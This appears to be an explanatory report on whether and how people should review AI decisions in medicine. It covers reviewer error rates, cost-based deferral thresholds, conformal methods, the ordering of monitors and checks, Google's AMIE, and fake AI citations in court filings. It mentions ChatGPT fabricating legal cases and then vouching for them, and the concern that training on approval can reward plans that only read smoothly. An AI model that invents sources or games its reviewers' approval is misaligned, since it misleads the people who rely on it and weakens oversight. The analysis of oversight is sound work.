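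*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* found that people did no better overall when they saw the AI's advice only if they asked for it. People asked when they were unsure, and then followed the advice more readily than advice they had not requested, whether it was right or wrong. When they did not ask, they avoided the AI's errors but made more errors on pairs that the AI had matched correctly. Other ways of delaying the advice also brought no significant overall gain.

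A benefits officer who opens the AI's recommendation only for difficult claims might also rely on it most where she is least able to judge it. But she can check the documents in a claim file, while a photograph gives her no information beyond what she and the AI have already seen. Results on faces are therefore weak evidence of how well she would review claims with the documents in front of her and time to read them.

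### Catching the mistyped creatinine

Suppose the dosing assistant has again copied the patient's creatinine as 1.06 instead of 1.6. It then uses a clearance of 38 mL/min instead of 25 and recommends twice the right dose. A pharmacist who reads the recommendation will see nothing wrong, because the clearance is correct for the miscopied creatinine and the dose is the one the label gives for that clearance.

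To catch the error, she needs to see the laboratory's own report next to the value the calculator used. A summary by the assistant isn't enough, because it may repeat the wrong number. She also needs to know that the dose depends on this value, so that she checks it first instead of focusing on the wording of the advice.

Whether the reviewer has time to compare the two numbers depends largely on the screen layout. Suppose the comparison takes ten seconds when the numbers are side by side and two minutes when she has to open the laboratory system and search for the report. Checking 10,000 decisions would then take about 28 hours with the first layout and 333 hours with the second. She must also be able to stop the dose before a nurse gives it. If she can only leave a comment for the prescribing doctor, the patient may have swallowed the drug before anyone reads it.

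Calculating the clearance before she sees the recommendation would help if she used the figure in the laboratory report. She would get 25, see that the assistant got 38, and have a discrepancy to trace, whereas the participants who listened to heart sounds could compare the AI's verdict only with their own impression. But if she used the assistant's figure of 1.06, she would also get 38, and the match would make her more confident in the wrong dose. A traffic light based on three other models would probably be green too if those models had also used 1.06.

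## Whether human review should be required

Giving a person the final say could make decisions worse if reviewers often miss a model's errors and sometimes reject its correct answers. Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla make this case for medicine in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an August 2026 opinion article in the medical journal JAMA.

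### The argument against a mandatory reviewer

Emanuel and colleagues argue that language models already match or beat doctors at five tasks: getting information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease. They add that a doctor who is less accurate than a model will often overrule it when it is right, so requiring doctors to approve every decision would lower the quality of care. They exclude physical work such as surgery and predict that autonomous AI will be ready for "some, maybe many" medical workflows by 2030. They also make an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten doctors, according to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026).

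Two of the four authors have money at stake. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, a virtual clinic that uses AI, and his father Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. Emanuel is a bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, where Baker-Butler is a research fellow. The American Medical Association (AMA), which insists that doctors stay in the loop, has an interest too, because it represents the doctors whose work is in question. In a survey reported in EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions*, 99% of physicians wanted physicians to keep final authority.

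Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) lists the article's main evidence:

| Model's result | Doctors' result | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 ranked the right diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases | 15.9% on 302 of the cases | Case descriptions, not patients in the room |
| Google's AMIE took a good medical history in 85% of consultations, according to physician judges | 50% | Actors playing patients |
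| Microsoft's diagnostic system was right about four times as often as doctors on 56 difficult cases | – | Doctors had no colleagues, textbooks or internet |
| A voice assistant found the best insulin dose in a median of 15 days | More than 56 days | Real patients with type 2 diabetes |

Stronger models now exist, so the gap on written cases has probably grown. But in most of the comparisons, the model received a case that someone had already written up.

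### Who supplies the facts

Robert Wachter, a physician who has written a book on AI in medicine, accepts that models often beat doctors when given curated facts, but he has doubts about what happens when the facts must come from a patient. *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026) includes a reply to those doubts from Emanuel and Baker-Butler.

Wachter pointed to a randomised study in *Nature Medicine* (2026) in which members of the public used language models to decide what to do about medical scenarios. According to UCSF CODEX's *Editor's Pick*, the models did well on their own, but people who used them made no better decisions, and sometimes worse ones. These users gave the models incomplete information, misunderstood some answers and did not always act on correct ones.

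Emanuel and Baker-Butler object that the participants were describing someone else's case. A participant who read that the patient had the worst headache of their life might type only "bad headache", while a real patient would know how bad it was. The objection is fair, but it also applies to the evidence they favour, since the actors who talked to AMIE were not ill either. Real patients may also leave out a symptom because they don't know it matters.

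The better evidence against requiring human review is a study of 461 real visits to a virtual clinic. An AI system questioned each patient in a chat and recommended treatment, and then a doctor saw the patient with access to that recommendation. Expert physicians rated the AI's recommendations above the doctors' final ones. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* points out that the complaints were simple, mostly respiratory or urinary, and that the experts did not grade blind. The AI's confidence was also too low to make a recommendation in 21% of cases, so those patients still needed a doctor.

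The insulin trial also involved real patients, and the most important information was their blood sugar, which they can measure at home. The argument against review is strongest for tasks like this, where routine measurements capture most of what matters. Medical Economics compares medicine with chess, in which computers playing alone had overtaken teams of people and computers by 2017. But unlike a chess program, which has the complete position, the dosing assistant cannot detect that a patient has become dehydrated since her last blood test.

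A nurse who notices that the patient is dehydrated can stop the order without choosing the dose herself. So missing facts are a reason to have someone examine the patient and be able to halt the process, but not a reason to have that person redo the model's reasoning as well.

Better performance on a task may not make patients healthier either. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, a specialist in diagnostic quality describes a randomised trial in Kenyan clinics in which an AI assistant improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but had no effect on how often treatment failed. The trial shows that the measures used in most of these comparisons can improve without any change in patients' outcomes. It tested AI as an aid to clinicians, so it doesn't refute a claim about AI working alone. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that researchers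 usually measured short-term task performance instead of patient outcomes.

### When people and models decide together

The claim that doctors worsen the results of a model that outperforms them rests largely on *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The paper compares people working with AI to either the people or the AI alone, whichever did better. It reports differences as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores.

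| Comparison | *g* |
|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 |
| People with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

On average, people did better with AI than without it, but the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. In one experiment, people scored 55% at spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. But at identifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

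Emanuel and colleagues treat old evidence inconsistently. According to epocrates, they dismiss a meta-analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of those studies used older versions of ChatGPT. Yet they use Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis, whose experiments are mostly even older. Emanuel and colleagues could answer that this analysis concerns how people use advice, which may change less than the models do. That is plausible, but the results varied enormously between experiments. In more than 95% of them, a person received the AI's output and then made the final decision, so the average mostly describes that one way of combining people and AI. Only three experiments divided the work in advance, giving the person and the AI the parts each did best.

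Most participants also had little chance to learn when the AI was wrong. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found only ten in which participants learned the right answers as they went along. When the AI explained its advice, people and AI together tended to outperform the better of the two working alone if people received this feedback (*g* = 0.3), and to do worse if they did not (*g* = −0.31). The uncertainty range for the first estimate includes zero, and no experiment deliberately varied feedback, so other differences between the studies could explain the gap. A clinic may also struggle to provide such feedback, because it often never learns whether a dose was right.

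A trial with 70 US doctors suggests the design of the tool matters. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues built a version of GPT-4 that analysed a case, compared its diagnoses with the doctor's, listed where they agreed and disagreed, and criticised both. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% for diagnostic reasoning, those who gave their own opinion first scored 82%, and those who used only conventional resources scored 75%. GPT-4 alone scored 87% (90% in the paper's abstract), not significantly different from the score of either group that worked with it. In an earlier trial with the same cases, GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%, while doctors using the ordinary chatbot reached 76%.

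The new design closed most of the gap, but the doctors still did not measurably improve the AI's score. The AI-alone figure comes from only 30 graded answers, so a moderate loss or gain could have gone unnoticed. The written cases also already included the examination findings, so the doctors had no chance to find anything new.

Everett and colleagues noticed that doctors and GPT-4 influenced each other. In a sample of cases where GPT-4 was given the doctor's answers first, its list of diagnoses included all three of the doctor's in 48% of cases, compared with 3% when it answered first. Showing the model a doctor's opinion before it answers may lose much of the benefit of a second opinion.

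UCSF CODEX describes a study that combined doctors' diagnoses for more than 2,000 written cases with those of five language models. The mixed groups outperformed individual doctors, individual models, and groups made up only of doctors or only of models, because doctors and models tended to miss different things. A computer combined the diagnoses, so no doctor could overrule a model. This suggests that a hospital could use what a doctor knows without always giving the doctor the final say.

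### Counting corrections and new mistakes

A reviewer's effect on accuracy follows the same formula as the effect of a model revising its own answers. It depends on how often the model is right at first, the share of its wrong answers that the reviewer corrects (*r*), and the share of its right answers that she changes to wrong ones (*s*).

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) gives enough detail to calculate these rates. In the study, 46 physicians answered multiple-choice questions on skin disease, first alone and then with an assistant that cited its sources. Over 736 decisions, their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, but by the study's counts the assistant alone was right 87.5% of the time. The physicians avoided 31 of the assistant's 92 errors, so *r* was 34%, but ended with wrong answers in 67 of the 644 cases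 where it was right, so *s* was 10.4%. The assistant made the physicians 11.8 percentage points more accurate, but they would have gained another 4.9 points by accepting all its answers.

Physicians who started with a wrong answer rejected the assistant's correct one 61 times, while physicians who started with the right answer kept it 31 times when the assistant was wrong. These counts support the claim that when doctors overrule a better model, they are wrong more often than right.

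The physicians did consider the citations when deciding whether to reject advice, however. When the assistant was wrong and they had the right answer, they kept theirs in 23 of 25 cases if they thought that no citation supported the assistant's answer, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought that one did. They were still too distrustful of answers that they thought had no supporting citation. When they saw no such citation and only one of the two answers was right, it was the assistant's in 50 of 75 cases. The assistant used Llama 4 Scout, which is far from the strongest model of 2026, so the same physicians would probably have lowered a better model's accuracy by more.

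Emanuel makes this point in *Ezekiel Emanuel* (Southwick, 2026) with a model that is right 99.9% of the time. A reviewer who corrected 34% of its errors would still lower its accuracy if she also changed more than about one in 3,000 of its right answers to wrong ones. But as the model improved, she might learn to accept nearly everything. She would then introduce few errors and correct few, and the main drawback of review would be the time it took her.

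Accuracy also gives every error equal weight. Vaccaro and colleagues note that people may be worth including if they prevent rare but very serious mistakes, even when they lower average performance. In Chanda and colleagues' study, the physicians introduced 67 errors and avoided 31, so their review would have reduced total harm if the avoided errors were, on average, more than about 2.2 times as harmful as the introduced ones. The study didn't measure harm, and exam questions would be a poor way to measure it. For drug X, preventing one dangerous overdose may justify several unnecessary delays, but not if the pharmacist also halves doses that patients need.

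### Reasons that do not depend on accuracy

Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman of Harvard, who also worked on the trial with 70 doctors, think that more accurate models would not settle whether human review should be required. According to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), they argue that a doctor's lasting role is accountability, which means accepting the risk of acting under uncertainty and answering for the result. Rodman has done unrelated work for Google, and Parsons reports no financial interest.

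Supporters of required human review argue in part that many treatment decisions have no single correct answer. One patient may accept a higher risk of bleeding to avoid a stroke, while another may not. A test that scores treatments against a guideline would count a choice that suits the second patient as an error. This limits what comparisons of accuracy can establish, although a model could also ask patients what they want.

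They also argue that someone who must answer for a decision and expects to see the patient again weighs the options differently. In their view, clinicians take this responsibility only if they still reason about the decision and have a stake in its outcome. By that standard, a doctor who signs fifty orders without reading them does not provide accountability. A hospital or developer could also be held accountable for harm without anyone reviewing each decision, but it would not have that personal relationship with the patient.

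Contestability is the ability of the person affected by a decision to challenge it and have someone reconsider it. A patient refused cover for an operation needs a reviewer who can reverse the refusal, but that review can happen after the decision. An appeal doesn't help a patient who has already taken the wrong dose, so the case for reviewing decisions beforehand is stronger when the harm is quick and permanent.

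The need for consent is a stronger argument for letting patients choose human review than for requiring it in every case. Patients cannot meaningfully agree to treatment by a model if they don't know that no doctor will check its decisions. Some who do know might prefer it, especially if the alternative is a long wait. A universal requirement would take that option away from them.

A reviewer might also notice that a model has begun to malfunction. Schlicker and colleagues' heart-sound experiment gives little reason to rely on this, since few participants noticed even a severe decline. But a hospital can track disagreements between doctors and a model only if some doctors judge cases themselves. It could get this information by having doctors judge a sample of cases.

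Wachter's comparison with doormen raises a broader worry, that people will discover what a job involved only after a machine has replaced the person who did it. Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that no one dies because a building keeps its doorman, while doctors misdiagnose about 12 million cases a year. Their reply shows that keeping doctors in charge also harms patients, but the number of human errors alone isn't enough to determine how many a model would prevent or what else patients would lose.

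### Responsibility without power

A reviewer can also serve mainly as someone to blame. In Health Populi's *Dr. Wachter Bets on A Giant Leap for AI in Health Care* (2026), Wachter recounts that Michelle Mello, a Stanford health law expert, asked whether it is fair to put a doctor in the loop of a system that has been right the last 20 times, and then leave the doctor to face the lawsuit when it goes wrong. The objection is strongest when the reviewer lacks the time or information to catch the error. The hospital and the developer can then point to a safeguard that could not have worked.

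The threat of a lawsuit can also change what reviewers decide. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes experiments in which mock jurors considered a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. Jurors sided with the patient more often if an AI had flagged the abnormality than if the AI had missed it too. When the AI had flagged it, 72.9% sided with the patient in the brain bleed case and 78.7% in the lung cancer case. Fewer did so when they learned the AI's error rate.

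Both cases involved a doctor who was wrong to overrule the AI. When a doctor rightly dismisses a false alarm, there is no injured patient to sue, so juries mostly see the overrulings that went badly. Radiologists therefore have a reason to follow up on flags they believe are false, which means more scans and more worry for patients.

The AMA wants new laws that protect doctors from liability when AI products harm patients and require AI companies to carry insurance. The liability protection would ease the pressure on doctors to agree with the AI. But Parsons and Rodman's argument depends on doctors having something at stake, so complete protection would weaken one of the main reasons for keeping them in charge. Protecting only doctors who checked the evidence and recorded their reasons would preserve more of that stake than protecting every doctor who signed off.

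### Losing the skill to review

People on both sides cite loss of skill. Emanuel and colleagues expect doctors to fall further behind as AI takes over their practice, citing the decline in unaided performance among doctors who used AI during colonoscopies. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, conclude that developers and employers should protect the skills that reviewers need. They build on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, and the less prepared they are for the rare cases in which they must take over.

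Mitchell and colleagues warn that tired reviewers could also make AI agents' plans harder to review. Developers often train models on people's approval, so if reviewers approve any plan that reads smoothly, training can reward smooth plans over sound ones. Mitchell and colleagues have not measured this possible feedback loop.

The recommended changes cover both software and working conditions. An agent could finish a logical unit of work before presenting it for review, instead of interrupting with dozens of requests for approval. Employers could rotate reviewers, have them regularly do the task without AI, and make sure that nobody reviews work they would profit from approving. Employers could also plant known errors and give reviewers who miss them a break or more training. Several of these measures don't rely on tired reviewers noticing that they are tired. Other recommendations have weaker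 support. For example, asking people to record their own answer first had mixed results in the experiments with doctors.

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest tracking how quickly reviewers approve outputs and how often they disagree with the agent. They acknowledge that employers could misuse this data to monitor staff. A drop in disagreement is also hard to interpret, because reviewers may have stopped paying attention or the agent may have improved. Checking whether reviewers catch planted errors can help distinguish the two.

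Hospitals would still need doctors' skills even if no doctor reviewed routine decisions. Emanuel accepts that hospitals will need capable doctors when a power cut or cyberattack takes the computers offline. Hospitals also need people who can label the cases used to test a model. They would therefore have to keep some doctors in practice, and any comparison with AI working alone should include that cost.

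### Deciding task by task

Oversight can involve more than one person. Banks (2026) argues in *Humans-around-the-loop* that its quality depends on relationships among the professionals who use a system, its developers and the people it affects. A pharmacist may understand an odd recommendation only after talking to a colleague, and may be unable to fix its cause without the developer. Banks warns that confident-sounding AI output can discourage professionals from seeking such advice. The theory has not been tested as a method of oversight, but it fits the finding that individual doctors struggle to notice when a system is failing. Sharing oversight also makes it easier for responsibility to become unclear, so a hospital would still have to name the person who can stop the model.

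Whether that person should approve every output depends on the task. Comparing the person's accuracy with the model's is a good starting point, but a less accurate person can still help if her errors differ from the model's and she can tell which cases she is likely to get right. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports a study of 227 radiologists whose accuracy did not improve on average with AI help, because they gave the AI's advice too little weight. AI help worked best when the radiologist was unsure and the AI was confident.

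A clinic could test this for drug X by comparing three sets of doses for the same patients: the assistant's alone, the pharmacist's alone, and those the pharmacist approves after seeing the assistant's. The pharmacist should have access to the patient and the laboratory, as she would at work, because a test on finished case notes would leave out information only she can add. The clinic should also record how serious each error is. If she mostly replaces right doses with wrong ones, her time may be better spent examining patients and checking the creatinine values before the assistant uses them.

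## Combining checks and deciding which cases a person sees

If a pharmacist doesn't approve every dose, the clinic needs a rule for choosing which doses she sees. Deferral means passing a case from the model to a person or a stronger check.

### When a review is worth its cost

A review is worthwhile if the harm it can be expected to prevent exceeds what it costs:

P(error) × harm × catch rate > cost of review

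P(error) is the chance that a given decision is wrong, and the catch rate is the share of wrong decisions that the reviewer corrects. Suppose a wrong dose of drug X does harm worth 2,000 and a review costs 20, in the same currency. A perfect reviewer should review every dose with P(error) above 20 ÷ 2,000 = 1%. A reviewer who catches 70% of errors prevents less harm per review, so her threshold is 20 ÷ (2,000 × 0.7), or about 1.4%.

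Reviewers also spoil some right decisions. If a reviewer changes 0.5% of right doses to equally harmful wrong ones, the threshold for review rises to about 2.1%. The figure for harm matters far more. If that figure is 200,000 instead of 2,000, a reviewer who catches 70% of errors and spoils no right doses should see any dose with more than a 0.014% chance of error, which probably means nearly all of them.

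### Estimating the chance of error

A threshold of 1.4% is useful only if the clinic can tell a 1% risk from a 3% risk. If the system estimates the risk at 0.5% when it is 5%, the clinic saves 20 by skipping a review that would have prevented an expected harm of 70.

A model's stated confidence is a weak guide to this risk, as Sánchez's tests showed, but the probabilities it assigns to its possible answers can be more informative. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) measured these probabilities for GPT-4o on multiple-choice questions and rescaled them to match its accuracy. The rescaled probabilities predicted its errors. They also predicted when GPT-4o would decline to answer if given that option, with an effect about ten times as large as that of question difficulty or the other factors tested. These results may not apply to newer models or to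 decisions that aren't multiple-choice, such as what to prescribe.

Another method is to ask the model the same question several times and measure how well its answers agree. *SAFESHIELD* (Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary, 2026) tested this on 400 answers from a small Qwen model, 64 of them hallucinated. A randomly chosen wrong answer showed less agreement than a randomly chosen right one 72% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The method cannot reveal an error that the model makes every time, such as using the same outdated creatinine value.

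A ranking of cases by risk also has to be converted into probabilities before the clinic can compare it with 1.4%. Zhang and colleagues did this for their guideline-based judge, which ran extra checks only on cases where its estimate was uncertain. Its Brier score, the average squared gap between the estimated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), was below 0.10, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50%.

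However, half the diagnoses in that test were wrong by design. In a clinic where 2% are wrong, a diagnosis that the judge rates as 50% likely to be wrong would have only about a 2% chance of being wrong, assuming the judge responds to right and wrong diagnoses as it did in the test. Unless the clinic recalibrated the estimates, it would send far too many cases to review.

A system can also learn from its reviewers, but they label only the cases it defers. If a few lucky results make one confidence level look safe, the system stops deferring those cases and receives no more labels that could correct the mistake. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard et al., 2026) therefore uses the lowest accuracy that is reasonably consistent with the reviews so far. With a threshold of 1%, no queue and a planned run of 50,000 cases, its formula keeps deferring cases at a given confidence level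 until about 1,300 reviews have found no error.

### Setting a threshold from past cases

Conformal methods set a threshold from labelled past cases and do not require the model's confidence to be a true probability. The clinic takes *n* past decisions with known right answers and gives each a confidence score. For each possible threshold, it counts *k*, the number of decisions that it would have released without review and that were wrong. It then picks the loosest threshold for which

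(*k* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 1) ≤ *α*

where *α* is the risk it will tolerate. The added 1 in the numerator treats the next case as a released error, which is the worst possibility. With 999 past decisions and *α* at 1%, the clinic can accept up to nine released errors. The chance that the next decision is both released and wrong is then at most 1%, even if the score is poor. A poor score only means that more cases go to review. For an *α* of 0.01%, the clinic would need at least 9,999 labelled decisions, with no released errors among them.

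*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that this guarantee limits released errors as a share of all decisions, not as a share of released answers. If the clinic releases only 1,000 of 10,000 decisions, a 1% limit on all decisions allows 100 errors among those 1,000, so one released dose in ten could be wrong. The guarantee is also an average over patients, so the errors could be concentrated among those with weak kidneys.

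It also assumes that past and future cases are exchangeable, as if they had been shuffled together. A revised label, a new version of the model or a change in the patients can break this assumption. The clinic then needs new labelled cases, which must include decisions that the system would release, because errors among deferred cases do not count towards *k*.

### When reviewers run out of time

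Suppose the assistant makes 10,000 dosing decisions, 200 of them wrong, and the clinic can reliably sort the decisions into four risk groups. The last column assumes the reviewer who catches 70% of errors.

| Chance of error | Decisions | Expected errors | Harm prevented per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 200 | 80 | 560 |
| 7% | 1,000 | 70 | 98 |
| 2% | 1,800 | 36 | 28 |
| 0.2% | 7,000 | 14 | 2.8 |

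At a threshold of 1.4%, the pharmacist reviews the first three groups, a total of 3,000 doses, and catches about 130 errors. If she has time for only 1,200 doses, she should review the first two groups, where she would catch 105 errors. This limit in effect raises her threshold to between 2% and 7%. The clinic would still gain by paying for the other 1,800 reviews, which would cost 36,000 and prevent harm worth about 50,000.

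Saketos and colleagues include the delay to that case and later ones in the penalty they assign to a review. If the penalty starts at 20 and each case in the queue adds 2, ten waiting cases raise it to 40 and the threshold for review from 1.4% to 2.9%. In their tests on mathematics and medical exam questions, allowing for the queue made a large difference when the experts could not keep up, but none otherwise. Their model assumes that experts never err. A threshold that rises with the queue also gives patients less protection on busy days, so a clinic might set a risk level above which a dose always waits for review.

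Ranking cases by risk alone can waste reviewers' time on errors they can't fix. In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) instead rank answers by review value. They multiply each answer's risk by how easily someone could correct it and how serious an error would be, then divide by the resources needed to review it. They compared the two rankings on 720 answers, half of them wrong, with time to review 144. Both rankings selected almost only wrong answers, but about 102 of those chosen by review value could be corrected from the evidence, compared with 43 of those chosen by risk.

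The ranking by value left more of the serious errors unreviewed, which is a drawback for a clinic. Park and colleagues gave credit only for correcting an answer, but a pharmacist can prevent harm by stopping a dose even if she doesn't know the right one. They also created the errors and assigned the scores for seriousness and ease of correction themselves.

### The order of checks

Exact checks usually come first because they cost almost nothing and can stop a case before anyone pays for a model or a person. Support checks and monitors follow, and people come last. If the first check stops a share *s* of cases, the average cost of running two checks is

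cost of first check + (1 − *s*) × cost of second check

Zhou and colleagues found that screening requests first cut a chatbot system's average time per request from 4.0 seconds to 0.3 on a set of 400 harmful requests. But most of those requests failed the first check. In a clinic where 98% of doses are right, nearly all doses go through every automatic check in any order, so the main saving is in the pharmacist's time. The order also matters because a monitor can't check a dose properly until it has the right clearance and the current label.

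Later checks should receive the evidence that earlier steps collected. When Zhou and colleagues withheld the retrieved passages from the final check, its decisions to release or block an answer were correct 69.5% of the time, down from 96.0%, and it blocked 34.0% of answers, up from 5.5%.

A dose that fails an exact check can go back to the assistant for correction, but the number of attempts should be limited because each one is another chance for a wrong dose to pass. Some cases should skip the remaining automatic checks and go straight to a person. If the record contains no creatinine result, for example, another model cannot supply one, and someone has to order a test. More checks also produce more false alarms, and if the checks tend to miss the same errors, they catch fewer additional errors than their separate catch rates suggest.

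### When a check fails or does not run

A system can block an output that fails a check, or record the failure and let the output through. Zhou and colleagues compared the two policies using the same screening step. The system stopped 81.5% of harmful requests when it enforced its rejections and 54.0% when it only recorded them. It refused about 10% of harmless requests under both policies, so letting flagged requests through did almost nothing to reduce mistaken refusals.

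The choice is harder when a check is unavailable. Suppose the clinic's monitor, which catches 90% of wrong doses, goes offline while 2% of doses are wrong. If staff would have corrected every error it caught, each dose released without it carries an extra expected harm of 0.02 × 0.9 × 2,000 = 36. Holding doses back is better as long as the delay causes less than 36 in expected harm per dose. A routine dose can often wait an hour, but an antibiotic for a life-threatening infection may not, so the clinic should decide in advance, for each drug, whether to hold doses when the monitor is offline.

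Sending every held dose to the pharmacist could overwhelm her. If the clinic releases doses instead, the software should show that the monitor did not run, because staff may otherwise take the lack of an alert to mean the dose is safe. In SAFESHIELD, when the search finds nothing relevant enough, the model answers without documents. That may be acceptable for general questions, but a dosing assistant that can't find the drug's label should stop.

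### Google's guardrailed AMIE

Google built a version of its medical chatbot AMIE that defers by type of decision instead of by estimated risk. It may question patients, but a physician has to approve every diagnosis and treatment recommendation. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, describe three components, all built on Gemini 2.0 Flash:

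- **Dialogue agent:** asks about symptoms, privately forms a list of possible diagnoses, asks further questions to tell them apart, and has the patient confirm a summary.
- **Guardrail agent:** checks each reply for individual medical advice before the patient sees it, and revises it up to three times.
- **Note agent:** writes a clinical note and a draft message to the patient.

The physician reads these later beside the full transcript. She can edit them, and then either sends the message or requests a follow-up consultation.

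Vedadi and colleagues tested the system with actors playing patients in 60 scenarios. Two groups of clinicians did the same task under the same restriction.

| | AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave no individual advice in the chat | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Ranked the right diagnosis first | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Overseeing physician sent the message, edited or not | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |

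Physicians normally give advice, and the clinicians had no training in withholding it, so the comparison probably understates their ability. Reviewing AMIE's cases took physicians about 40% less time than full consultations by text had taken in an earlier study.

The physicians' review did not clearly improve AMIE's work. Their edits made its diagnoses better in at most 6.7% of scenarios and worse in 21.7%. Independent raters approved of only half of the final decisions on AMIE's cases, and their most common objection was to how the physician had edited the notes. The physicians also had little information that AMIE lacked. AMIE's questions covered 64% of the warning symptoms listed for each scenario, more than those of either group of clinicians, but a physician reading the transcript cannot learn about a symptom that nobody mentioned unless she contacts the patient.

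In a later study, *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 real patients at a Boston clinic chatted with a newer version of AMIE before an appointment. This version told patients about possible diagnoses while a physician watched live, so the study did not test approval after the chat.

The supervising physicians never had to stop a chat for safety, though by the rule of three the true rate of such stops could still be as high as 3%. They added remarks in three cases, one of them because AMIE had described a past operation as upcoming. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), which covers the version published in *The Lancet*, reports that the supervisors corrected or added to up to six chats. In 16 of the 60 surveys returned, clinicians said they had not had a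 chance to read AMIE's transcript or summary before the visit. A nationwide randomised study with Included Health, a US healthcare provider, is ongoing, according to Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations*.

### Drug X with every check in place

The clinic can now put the checks for drug X in order. The patient's creatinine is 1.6, which gives a clearance of 25 and half the usual dose. An older result of 1.3 would give a clearance of 31 and the full dose.

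| Error | What stops it | What this depends on |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant copies 1.6 as 1.06 | The calculator takes the value directly from the laboratory database | A correct entry by the laboratory |
| The assistant uses the old label, with a threshold of 20 | Retrieval selects the version in force | The new label being in the collection |
| The latest result is 1.3, from three weeks ago | A rule rejects results more than seven days old | Someone having written that rule |
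| The assistant recommends the full dose at a clearance of 25 | The rule check | A correct translation of the label |
| The assistant adds an invented instruction for elderly patients | A support check compares each claim with the label | The checker noticing that the label contains no such instruction |
| The drug is dangerous with another medicine she takes | A monitor reads the pharmacy's list | A complete list |
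| Yesterday's result was 1.3, but she has since become dehydrated and her kidneys have worsened | A nurse or doctor sees her and orders a new test | Authority to delay the dose |

An outdated label could let the same error through every layer. If nobody has loaded the new label, the rule check, the support check and the monitor all rely on the old one, and so does the pharmacist if her screen shows the same text. They will all accept the full dose at a clearance of 25. A daily comparison with the manufacturer's current label would catch the error, but adding more checks that use the same collection would not.

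The dehydrated patient also passes every automatic check. The clinic could still pick her out by sending cases close to the threshold to a person, since a rise in creatinine from 1.3 to 1.35 would bring her clearance below 30. Suppose such cases have a 5% chance of error. A pharmacist who sees only the record might catch one in twenty of these errors, so her review would prevent an expected harm of 5 at a cost of 20. A nurse at the bedside who caught 70% of them would prevent an expected harm of 70. The clinic should therefore send this case to the nurse, even if the pharmacist knows more about the drug. If the patient shows no signs of illness, the nurse may also miss the problem, and only a new blood test would reveal it.

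## What has happened in courts, clinics and insurance

Drug X and its clinic are invented, but lawyers, doctors and insurers already use AI for high-stakes work. There is some record of which errors their checks caught and missed. The record is longest for the courts, because judges often write public decisions when they discover an error.

### Fake cases in court filings

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury lawsuit in New York, two lawyers used ChatGPT for research because their legal research subscription gave them limited access to federal decisions. Their brief cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the court and the opposing side questioned these, the lawyers went back to ChatGPT for confirmation and submitted the opinions it wrote, which contained more fake citations. In June 2023, the judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000, according to Damien Charlotin's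 *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of such decisions.

Looking up a fake case in a legal database would normally show that it doesn't exist, but one of these cases briefly got into the databases. The judge had attached the fake opinion, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, to his ruling as an example. Westlaw and Lexis loaded its full text along with the ruling and turned its citations into links, which led to other fake cases (UNC Law Library, *Handling Hallucinations*, 2026). The publishers removed the text within days and now put warnings on decisions that discuss fake citations.

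In April 2025, Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, started his database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It also includes a few decisions in which AI use was alleged but never confirmed. The database held 712 decisions in late December 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025) and 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026).

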